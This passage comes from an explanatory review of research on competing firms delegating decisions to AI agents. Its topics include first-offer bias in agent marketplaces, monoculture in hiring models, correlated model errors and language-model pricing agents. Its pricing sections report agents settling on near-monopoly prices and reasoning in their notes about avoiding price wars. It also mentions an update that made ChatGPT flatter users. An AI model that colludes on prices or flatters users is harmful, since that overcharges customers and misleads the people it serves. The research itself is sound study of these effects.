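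Agents can also push firms into a race to reply fastest, which has little to do with price or quality. Microsoft's researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market with invented customers and businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves certain dishes and has free parking, question several restaurants' agents and place an order. Every model tested strongly favored the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A restaurant would then gain by answering a fraction of a second sooner, but its customers would hardly benefit, and the advantage would disappear once every restaurant answered as quickly.

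### The investment race in trading

In trading, competition also reduces the profit available to compete for. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models a market where each institution chooses between AI and human analysis. The institutions seek alpha, which is profit beyond the normal reward for taking risks, by trading on patterns that predict prices. Buying an underpriced asset raises its price, so a pattern gradually disappears as institutions trade on it.

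A pattern fades at a natural rate θ per month. AI traders add δ, which increases with their number and with how similar their predictions are. The time it takes a pattern to lose half its value is

h = ln 2/(θ + δ).

Meng and Chen set the monthly rate at which a trading pattern decays (θ) at 0.012, which gives a half-life (h) of 58 months without AI. If AI adds about 0.0265 to that rate (δ), the half-life falls to 18 months. In their equations, the profit available from a pattern is proportional to its half-life, so it drops by about 69% before subtracting the cost of the AI (calculated from their formulas).

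Institutions may keep investing in AI anyway. Meng and Chen describe a "Red Queen equilibrium", named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. The institutions' alpha only just covers what they spend on AI, but one that stopped investing would do worse, partly because managers who depart from what their peers are doing risk their reputations. In the model, the equilibrium exists only if this career concern is strong enough, so it depends partly on managers' personal interests, which may differ from those of their firms.

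If AI trading adds to δ, it follows directly from the equations that patterns last for less time. It is less certain that the advantages cancel completely. Meng and Chen only sketch the proof of this in the main text, and they rely on the condition that an institution indifferent between AI and human analysis breaks even. But institutions in the model pay different costs for AI, and one with lower costs should still make a profit, so the total needn't be zero without a further assumption.

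The evidence doesn't test either result. The 18 months is an input, because Meng and Chen choose δ to match it. Their finding that institutions' portfolios became 42% more similar from 2013 to 2024 comes from synthetic portfolios, built to resemble the statistics of real filings. The fall in the typical quantitative fund's alpha from 3.6% to 1.0% a year also comes from simulated returns. They propose ways to isolate the effect of AI in real data and give the signs they expect, but accept that a causal link has yet to be established.

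The model's dates are also inconsistent. AI adoption in the model is below 20% until about 2012, but Meng and Chen use a figure of 70% to explain the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The higher figure seems to include all kinds of automated trading, which they elsewhere exclude from their definition.

If the cancellation occurred, it would be close to the strong form of a mutually destructive equilibrium, because the institutions earned positive alpha from human analysis before AI. Other investors might benefit, because prices would be more accurate on average and professionals would have fewer mistakes to exploit. The model also predicts deeper crashes when many AI systems sell at once, and people who never chose to use AI would share those losses.

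## When many firms rely on the same model

In Meng and Chen's trading model, AI makes profitable patterns disappear sooner, partly because the institutions' systems make similar predictions. Using similar systems can hurt competing firms even when each has configured its assistant honestly and cautiously. Firms that use the same model to choose employees or suppliers may overlook the same good options and compete for the same obvious ones. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out.

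### Two firms and three candidates

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether a shared tool can lower the quality of decisions even when it works as intended. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

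In their illustration, the vendor ranks candidate A first and C second, while Firm 1's own ranking puts B first. If Firm 1 uses its own ranking and Firm 2 uses the vendor's, they hire B and A. If both use the vendor's, they hire A and C. Suppose A is the best candidate and C the worst. The vendor ranked A correctly, but its mistake about C hurts whichever firm hires second, and neither firm uses another ranking that could have caught the mistake.

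One draw doesn't show that sharing is worse on average, because private rankings contain more mistakes. To compare the averages, suppose the three candidates are worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose each such pair divides the probability of a private ranking by 2 and that of the vendor's ranking by 2.2. The best candidate then comes first 57% of the time in a private ranking and 60% of the time in the vendor's. The table shows the average value of each firm's hire in thousands of dollars (calculated from Kleinberg and Raghavan's model).

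| | Rival ranks privately | Rival uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm ranks privately** | 62.07, 62.07 | 61.35, 64.08 |
| **Firm uses the vendor** | 64.08, 61.35 | 61.94, 61.94 |

Using the vendor is a dominant strategy, so both firms use it and make slightly worse hires than before the vendor existed. This is the strong form of a mutually destructive equilibrium. A firm that went back to its own ranking alone would drop to 61.35.

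But the loss is only about $130 per hire. If the vendor's ranking saves more than that in recruiters' time, both firms are better off using it. The dilemma exists only if the vendor puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm would keep its own ranking if its rival used the vendor's. Above it, both firms gain from using the vendor's ranking, even though they share it.

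### The theorem

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the dilemma can arise whenever two conditions hold:

1. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second choice.
2. A firm that hires second, using its own ranking, does better on average if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

Under the first condition, the firm that hires second would rather make a fresh ranking than take the next name on a list its rival has already used. If both conditions hold, then for any level of private accuracy there is a higher level of vendor accuracy at which using the vendor is strictly dominant for each firm, even though both would do better if both used private rankings.

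The proof looks for the vendor accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the vendor is indifferent between the two rankings. If the vendor were only as accurate as the firm, the first condition would make the firm prefer its own ranking. If the vendor were nearly perfect, the firm would prefer the vendor's. The point of indifference therefore lies somewhere above the firm's own accuracy. Let V(own choice, rival's choice) be the average value of a firm's hire. At that point,

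V(vendor, vendor) = V(private, vendor) < V(private, private).

The inequality follows from the second condition, because a rival that uses the vendor's ranking leaves weaker candidates for other firms. If the vendor is slightly more accurate, this breaks the tie in its favor but doesn't close the gap.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. In the textbook example, 4,000 drivers split evenly between two routes and each takes 65 minutes. Then a shortcut that takes no time to drive connects the quicker part of each route. Each driver saves time by using it whatever the others do, but when everyone uses it, they crowd the same stretches of road and each takes 80 minutes.

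Some kinds of ranking error don't produce the hiring dilemma. The conditions for it always hold in the Mallows model, and they hold for three candidates when the errors follow a bell curve. With 15 candidates and more frequent extreme errors, the first condition can fail, and a firm may even do better by sharing its rival's ranking. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, so each firm does best with the most accurate one.

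The effect can also be small with more firms. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average hire is worth 0.551 with the vendor and 0.552 without it. They find a larger loss, about 4%, in an example where the average candidate is worth zero, so any given drop in quality is a larger share of the total.

### How much firms can lose

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that in any equilibrium, the firms together keep at least half the value they would get from the best possible combination of rankings. The result covers any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg. Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the original model.)

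The proof compares the people firms hire in equilibrium with those they would hire under the best combination of rankings. When a firm's turn comes in equilibrium, the person it would hire under the best combination is either already taken by an earlier firm or still available. If the people already taken account for at least half the best total, the equilibrium hires are worth at least half too, because they include those people. Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half. Each firm whose person is available could do at least as well as hiring that person by switching to the ranking it would use in the best combination. No firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting at least half the best total.

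This guarantee only limits the worst case, so it allows a loss of 40% as well as the 0.2% in the example above. It also assumes that no hire is worth less than zero. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if bad hires can cost more than they bring in, sharing a ranking can turn the total from positive to negative. The guarantee also requires every ranking to be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. It weakens as violations of this condition grow, and it disappears if they have no limit. A shared bias against a group of good candidates could violate the condition, so the guarantee may be weak or absent in one of the most worrying cases.

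Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that firms' freedom to opt out also limits the harm. If all of a firm's competitors rely on the same narrow information, it can look elsewhere and find good candidates they have missed. This should keep firms from staying with a very poor shared tool. But the two firms in the table are already free to leave, and leaving on its own would cost either firm about $590 per hire. So the freedom to opt out limits how large the loss can get but doesn't remove it.

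Hedden and Raghavan also reply that a vendor could pool the firms' separate judgments into one shared ranking. In their simulated markets with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' independent estimates led to the best hires. Separate rankings were a close second, and an ordinary shared ranking was further behind. Hedden and Raghavan accept that pooling may be impractical, because the vendor might have to repeat the work of every firm that collects its own data.

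They find a different objection to monoculture more convincing. A system that always recommends whoever looks best today never gets evidence that it has underrated someone else. If there are several separate systems, one of them may recommend that person. In their simulations, a shared system failed more often than separate ones to identify the better of two options.

The firms' losses are much larger in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), which studies markets with many firms. An applicant gets an offer from every firm whose estimate of them exceeds a common cutoff, and accepts the offer they like best. When firms judge independently, an applicant needs only one high estimate to get an offer. Firms sometimes overestimate both weak and strong applicants, but with many firms, a strong applicant's highest estimate is nearly always above a weak one's. The firms therefore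 hire almost only the best people, even if each firm is a poor judge. When the firms share a ranking, a mistake in it affects all of them.

That result holds only if very large errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when such errors are common enough, independent judgment becomes no better than hiring at random, as Peng and Garg proved in later work.

In Peng and Garg's model, a shared ranking doesn't hurt applicants as a group. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people find work whether firms share a ranking or each use their own. With a shared ranking, anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take their favorite job. Firms lose from the poorer selection, and some strong applicants miss out, but the applicants who get hired are happier with their jobs.

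Much of the disagreement comes from whether firms can choose their rankings. Peng and Garg compare a market where every firm must share a ranking with one where none does, while in the models with small or limited losses, each firm decides whether to share. The case against sharing also assumes that the alternatives to the shared tool make independent mistakes. If another vendor's tool makes the same errors, a firm gains little by switching to it or by combining the two.

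### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

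Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for shared companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in nearly every case where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. A firm that switches vendors to get a second opinion may therefore get a less independent one as models improve.

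*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Comparing this with random choice makes the agreement look more striking than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably cluster on them too. The results still suggest that the models' mistakes are far from independent. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The vote counted weak models as much as strong ones, which may explain part of the poor result.

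Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, and compared some of these ratings with their own. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, a single estimate has a typical error of 0.5. Averaging 25 estimates would cut this to 0.1 if their errors were independent, but only to about 0.41 if the errors had a correlation of 0.65. The true correlation may be lower, since any quirk in the researchers' own ratings counts as an error for both models.

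Models trained separately can still make the same mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study what happens when several models learn from the same data. Suppose 1 applicant in 1,000 has an unusual but excellent background, and the data cover 1,000 people. The data have a 37% chance of including nobody with that background, in which case every model may reject such applicants. With data on 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. Retraining on the same data can't supply the missing examples, but it can help when a mistake comes from random choices in the training procedure.

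Employers can do better with less diverse models if those models are more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from one of several companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

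### Applicants whom every employer rejects

Hiring records show that people can face the same rejection many times. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model then compared their results with those of the employer's current staff in the same role. Employers usually rejected anyone the model didn't recommend.

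Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than chance would predict. The researchers then calculated how the models would have rated every applicant for every position, and found that each applicant would have received at least one recommendation. To bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, a person would have to apply to 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and the rate of repeated rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

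The models could also disadvantage the same groups repeatedly. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the model recommended Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than the most successful group, less than four-fifths as often. The overall recommendation rates didn't show this problem because none of them fell below that threshold.

These models were specialized, and most weren't identical. Each employer influenced its model by choosing which employees the model learned from, but 12 of the games were the same for every position. Firms can therefore configure their models differently and still make similar decisions because they rely on the same measurements.

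Rejected applicants were harmed, but the records don't show that employers lost anything. They also don't show that more people ended up without work, since another applicant may have taken each job. Kim and colleagues' simulation has the same limitation. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked interviewees at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the applicants the models excluded may have been unsuitable for the job, though.

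### When every assistant picks the same option

Shared preferences hurt firms directly when they all want something that only a few of them can have. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated 50 companies whose AI assistants each had to find a truck every day for 30 days. Each assistant ranked three of 20 carriers with limited capacity, and the load went to the first one with room.

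On the first day, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on average. Assistants built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favored the same carrier when given the same set. This consensus didn't last, because full carriers turned loads away and raised their prices. With OpenAI's model, the top three carriers' share settled at about 42%, compared with 18% for random choice. But by then the average price had risen from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight, and the shippers' surplus had halved.

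Splitting the shippers among the three AI vendors had no clear effect. Showing the assistants how much capacity each carrier had left reduced the top three carriers' share from 46% to 29% and roughly doubled the shippers' surplus. So in this market, the information in the configuration mattered more than the choice of model. But with only five runs for most settings, the simulation could have missed a modest benefit from mixing vendors. It also had no human shippers for comparison, and people given the same list might have crowded around a cheap, reliable carrier too.

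A firm could tell its assistant to avoid whatever its rivals will choose. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how well models follow such an instruction. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name a city, a color or another item from an open-ended category. Some only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching a partner's answer, and others for giving a different one.

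| Chance that two players give the same answer | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

When models were rewarded for differing, agreement between copies fell by more than half but remained far above the human level. Ezaki and colleagues describe this result as models keeping their usual similarity, which understates the drop. The models' written reasoning often included the need to pick something obscure, but copies of the same model then tended to pick the same obscure thing. Two copies of one model, Gemma 3 27B, agreed 93% of the time under this reward.

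Using different models helped a great deal here, unlike in the freight market. Having a model list many answers and then pick one at random also helped. A firm whose assistant looks for overlooked suppliers could do the same, but a general instruction to be original will work less well if rivals give the same model that instruction. The high agreement when matching is rewarded is also relevant to rivals that let the same model set their prices.

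### When a shared vendor fails

These effects all occur while the shared model is working normally, but an outage, a faulty update or an attack can also hit every customer of a vendor at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but many of the machines had to be repaired by hand. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at about $500 million, while its main competitors recovered sooner. Firms that run their AI assistants on one vendor's model depend on that vendor in a similar way to CrowdStrike's customers.

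A firm can prepare for an outage by keeping a second vendor's model ready, even if that model makes all the same mistakes. The backup doesn't prevent shared errors in normal use, which are harder to notice than outages. An update can cause outages or introduce shared errors, as when OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users while the service kept running. A shared vendor can at least correct such a mistake for all its customers at once.

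Outages alone would give competing firms a reason to choose different vendors. Suppose two shops each make 1,000 sales a day through their assistants, and each vendor's service is down on 1% of days. If the shops use different vendors, each loses customers to its rival when its own assistant is down and gains them when its rival's is down, so the losses and gains cancel out. If they share a vendor and half the customers don't come back after an outage, each shop loses 5 sales a day on average.

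Suppose a third vendor offers a better model, which takes 20 sales a day from a rival that doesn't have it. A shop that switches alone gains 20. If its rival has already switched, switching too reduces its loss from 20 to 5. Both shops therefore switch, and each sells 5 fewer a day than when they used different vendors. If the better model also brought each shop more than 5 new customers a day, instead of only moving customers between them, both would gain from sharing it.

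## Assistants that set prices: price wars or high prices

Competing firms that let AI assistants set their prices could end up in a price war or with lasting high prices. Only a price war could meet the strict test for a mutually destructive equilibrium, because high prices benefit the firms at their customers' expense. Most research on pricing agents is about high prices, but its experiments also show which configurations lead to undercutting.

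### How high prices last without an agreement

In the delegation example, the two broadband companies both charged 60 when their agents used the true cost. This is the competitive price, and anything above it is supracompetitive. The monopoly price was 80. With the same demand and costs, the companies earn:

| Prices (A, B) | Profit (A, B) |
|---|---|
| 80, 80 | 1,600, 1,600 |
| 66⅔, 80 | 2,133, 533 |
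| 60, 60 | 1,200, 1,200 |
| 45, 45 | 375, 375 |

If both companies charge 80, A can gain 533 in one month by undercutting B. If B responds by charging 60 from then on, A earns 400 less in every later month than when both charged 80. By the formula for the discount factor δ, the companies can keep the high price without speaking to each other if δ is at least 533/(533 + 400), or about 0.57.

Firms can see their rivals' prices more easily than their rivals' prompts. A rival sees a price cut as soon as it appears, and pricing software can match it within minutes, so the first company to cut may gain extra customers for an hour instead of a month. That makes high prices much easier to sustain, although charging 60 forever is also an equilibrium.

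The last row of the table shows a price war, with both companies charging less than the competitive price. This isn't an equilibrium in a single round, because either company would earn more by raising its price to 55.

### From Q-learning to language models

Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning programs compete on price. A Q-learning program estimates how much each price will earn in the long run, given the prices both sellers last charged, and updates that estimate after every round. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price and to punish a price cut with a temporary price war.

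This took around 1.5 million rounds, according to *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026). At one price change every 15 minutes, that many rounds would take about 43 years, and the firms would lose money on experiments during that time.

Language models can arrive at high prices without this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. One prompt included an instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability. Another included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentioned cooperation, but prices rose above the competitive level with both, and the first often brought profits close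 to the monopoly level.

The agents often wrote in their notes about avoiding a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and the agent set a significantly higher price next.

Newer models don't all behave this way. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. In this market, the product costs 1 to supply, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. With the profit-protecting prompt, 76% of the 21 runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the price-cutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level.

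Luo and colleagues couldn't repeat the original test because the vendor had withdrawn the models. They gave newer models, including GPT-5 mini, a similar prompt, and the agents charged the competitive price from most starting points. Bichler and colleagues, however, got prices near the monopoly level with Gemini 3 Flash.

### What a pricing agent sees

Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they read raw price histories but let them fall when they read summaries. The two setups also differed in other ways, so the researchers changed one feature at a time to see which mattered. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when agents were restricted to a list of 21 prices or had to state a probability for each price. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the raw history with a summary each roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive price. With all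 the changes together, only 13% of the gap remained. Each result comes from five runs, which sometimes varied widely.

The raw-history agents also kept prices high when the two products were identical and every customer bought the cheaper one. High prices are hardest to maintain in this kind of market, because the competitive price is barely above cost. The agents often wrote in their notes that they avoided undercutting a rival in case it responded with lower prices. Customers kept 15% of the total gain from trade in these markets, compared with 95% when both agents read summaries.

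Firms may adopt language models even if they don't expect high prices. The summary-reading agent, a language model, earned 71% to 72% of the profit when it competed with four standard learning algorithms for 2,000 rounds. These algorithms adjust their prices according to the profits they have earned and need between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle. The language model undercut them while they were still learning.

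Faster algorithms did better. One used the rival's observed price to calculate what every other price would have earned, and it took 71% of the total profit over 300 rounds against a raw-history agent. So language models don't always beat existing pricing software, and a firm with good data on rivals' prices may have little reason to switch to them.

Most of the standard pricing algorithms eventually bring prices down to the competitive level when they compete with each other. If a firm replaces its algorithm with a language model to gain an advantage, and its rival does the same, their customers could end up paying more, even though the first firm to switch was cutting prices.

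Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent that read raw histories with one that read summaries. When both could see the other's price, the raw-history agent soon held the highest allowed price. The summary-reading agent matched that price in two-thirds of the rounds and slightly undercut it in the rest, taking the whole market each time it did. Together they earned 98% of the monopoly profit, and the summary-reading agent got 66% of that.

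These results suggest the following choice between configurations. Profits are percentages of the monopoly profit for the whole market, calculated from the published shares.

| | Rival reads raw histories | Rival reads summaries |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm reads raw histories** | 42.5, 42.5 | 33, 65 |
| **Firm reads summaries** | 65, 33 | 2.5, 2.5 |

If these figures held, each firm would want the configuration its rival didn't have, as in the game of chicken. The firms do worst when both read summaries, but that isn't an equilibrium, because either could raise its profit from 2.5 to 33 by switching. In each of the two equilibria without random choices, one firm holds the price up and the other undercuts it, and customers pay nearly the monopoly price. If the firms choose at the same time, both could still end up with 2.5 by mistake.

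The table is only a rough guide because the mixed results come from a single run, and the agents behind the 2.5 figure updated their prices less often and couldn't see their rival's prices. When the summary-reading agent in the mixed market also couldn't see its rival's price, the average price was lower and moved in cycles, but it stayed well above the competitive level.

Adding sellers changed the outcome in ways that are hard to predict from the two-seller tests. Markets with three sellers and a mix of configurations ended close to the competitive price, while four raw-history agents settled on the highest allowed price and split the profit equally. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these markets only once.

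### When firms choose their pricing strategies

We may learn little from seeing two agents cooperate if either owner could earn more with a different agent. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the choice of strategy as a meta-game, in which each firm picks a pretrained pricing policy and how fast it will adapt to the rival. Some policies had learned to cooperate with their training partner, and some of these were also hard to exploit. The strategies then competed for 10,000 rounds, equivalent to about three months of price changes every 15 minutes.

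With Q-learning and equal costs, high prices could be an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, both firms choose a cooperative policy that adapts quickly, and they gain about 70% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits. In another, they choose at random among several strategies and gain about 50%. An agent that started without training gained about 65% against another like it. But most trained agents could exploit it, so a firm would have no reason to choose it. This weakness would not show up in a test that only pairs identical agents.

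Cooperation largely disappeared when one firm's costs were 1 and the other's 0.8. The firm with lower costs did best with an uncooperative policy that hardly adapted, and its rival chose policies that were hard to exploit. Calvano and colleagues had found that high prices survived an even larger difference in costs, but their firms used identical settings. Letting each firm choose its own strategy seems to explain why the results differ. Prices also fell when both firms' costs dropped to 0.8, and when the policies started with pessimistic estimates of what cooperation would earn.

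Luo and colleagues then tested six GPT-5 mini strategies, which differed in the advice they gave the agent and the record of earlier play it could read. They found two equilibria in which both firms chose the same strategy and earned close to the monopoly profit. In both equilibria, the agents had read records of play against a partner that rewarded cooperation. One of these strategies could restore high prices after a long period of competition.

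A firm could therefore encourage high prices by choosing which past results its agent reads, without mentioning cooperation in the prompt. But these games lasted only 50 rounds, with four possible prices and equal costs. The result for unequal costs applies only to Q-learning.

Firms can also use a language model to improve their prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), one model reviewed the results of a two-seller market and rewrote the agents' instructions over three rounds. The new instructions included advice such as keeping a stable discount relative to the rival. Prices became steadier, including in markets that weren't used in the rewriting, and each seller's profit moved closer to its monopoly level.

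However, total profit didn't change significantly. The improvement in each seller's distance from monopoly profit was significant only at p = 0.03 in the final round, which is weak evidence if one also tests the earlier rounds. Both sellers also used the same optimized prompt. That could happen if a vendor tuned one pricing assistant for all its customers, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each firm optimized its own prompt to beat the other.

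### Quantities and training

Agents that choose quantities can also raise prices. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had language models choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. The market price then depended on total output, as it did for the two cement makers. Output stayed below the Nash equilibrium level, and prices reached two or three times the equilibrium price at most. (The abstract says 200% above it and the introduction 200% of it.)

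The agents made nearly optimal choices against rivals that played a fixed equilibrium strategy or responded optimally to the previous round, so lack of skill alone doesn't explain their behavior. Their investment decisions were also closer to optimal than their output decisions. In markets with firms of different sizes, the larger firms held back output, while small ones produced about the equilibrium amount or more.

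In the cement market, two such agents might each ship 15 units instead of 20, which would raise the price from 60 to 70 and each firm's profit from 400 to 450. Strategic delegation theory predicts that the owners would choose more aggressive goals for their agents and earn less as a result. The owners in the experiment couldn't choose their agents' goals, so it doesn't contradict the theory, but it shows that ready-made agents may start out more cooperative than the theory assumes.

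Training can change that starting position. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on simple economic games. A self-interested version learned to maximize its own payoff, and a moral version learned to also consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. With a prompt that tended to produce high prices, the original model charged close to the monopoly price, the self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive price. With a prompt that stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version went below it.

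The moral version's low prices are surprising because two sellers who each asked what would happen if both acted the same way would find that the monopoly price earns them the most. The training may have taught a broader idea of good behavior that includes customers. Whatever the reason, a firm that buys a model trained to be moral can't assume that the model will protect the firm's profits.

### What brings high prices down

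High prices are easiest to sustain when the agents are alike. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* with agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to look when maximizing profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
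| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One with full price data, one with limited data | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| One language model, one Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

In the repeated game, a high price lasts only if both companies are patient enough. If one broadband company has a δ of 0.9 and the other 0.5, the second will undercut a price of 80, because its δ is below 0.57. So a manager who tells an assistant to hit this month's sales target can end a high price that the rival's assistant would have kept. Limited data has a similar effect, because an assistant can't credibly threaten to punish price cuts that it can't reliably detect.

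Using a smaller model made almost no difference to the final price, although agreement took longer. The larger model tended to lead on price and the smaller one followed. Differences between firms' models therefore don't guarantee competition.

A single human could also bring prices down. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study N sellers of an identical product whose AI agents have settled on equilibrium strategies. One seller then goes back to setting prices by hand, using any method that does about as well over time as the best fixed price would have done. If that seller was earning no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most

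(ln N + 1)/N,

where 1 is the highest possible price and the cost is zero. That is about 0.52 with five sellers and 0.33 with ten.

The proof relies on the fact that a typical seller among many earns only a small share of the total profit. In equilibrium, this seller can't gain by switching methods, so it would also earn little by switching to the simple method. But a seller using that method always earns a substantial part of the available profit, however many rivals there are, so the market price after the switch must be low.

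The result fails if the AI agents can adapt to which seller has gone back to manual pricing, since prices can then stay high. Collina and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which wider use of pricing algorithms raised prices. In another experiment they cite, markets that mixed humans and algorithms had lower prices than all-human markets.

Some simple rules help keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues paired a raw-history agent with a rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step otherwise. From the third round, the agent copied the rule's price, so both always made a sale and the rule kept raising its price. Both prices reached the highest allowed level in round 21 and stayed there. A shopkeeper using this rule would have helped overcharge customers without intending to.

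Regulators could also try to change the agents' behavior directly. Garra tested three measures, using the profit-protecting prompt that had produced high prices. Without any of them, the average price was 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market cut this to 24%, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price.

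Subtracting expected damages from the profits reported to the agents worked better, cutting the figure to 8%. The deduction grew with each seller's accumulated overcharge and with the chance of detection. The agents were shown only the lower profits, not the formula. Adding a third seller that charged random prices around the old competitive level pushed prices too low, below the new competitive level, and any extra seller would increase competition somewhat. These results are preliminary because they come from one model, with seven runs per condition.

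Keppo and colleagues also found that agents running on GPT-5 mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Such instructions may help an honest deployer, but a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to add them. Deshpande and Jacobson propose requiring only the largest firms to respond optimally to the market, a rule that restored competitive prices in their simulations. A regulator would need to know a lot about costs and demand to check whether a firm was complying.

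These simulations leave out much of what limits prices in real markets. They usually have a fixed set of sellers, so high profits can't attract new ones. Most have two sellers with one product each and demand that stays the same from round to round. Changing demand can make restraint harder to sustain, but it doesn't necessarily end high prices. They persisted when Tian let customers' sensitivity to price change gradually, and Fish and colleagues reported that their main results survived some random noise. None of the simulations combined changing demand with free entry and many sellers.

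### Petrol stations and apartment rents

Keppo and colleagues point out that there is little public data on firms using language models to set prices, because the practice is so recent. The available market evidence is about older pricing algorithms and shared pricing software.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had detailed price records because stations must report price changes to the authorities, but they didn't know which stations used the software. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in behavior, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Stations with unusual profits might be more likely to adopt the software, so the researchers used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

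In the 2020 version of the study, adoption raised the average margin by about 9% at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without any. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software, but they rose by about 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which suggests the algorithms gradually learned not to undercut each other.

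These increases are in the margin, which is a small part of the price at the pump. The main weakness is that the researchers had to guess which stations adopted the software and when. But if the software had only helped stations predict demand, isolated stations should have gained too. The pattern also resembles Keppo and colleagues' result, in which high prices depended on both sellers using a similar kind of agent.

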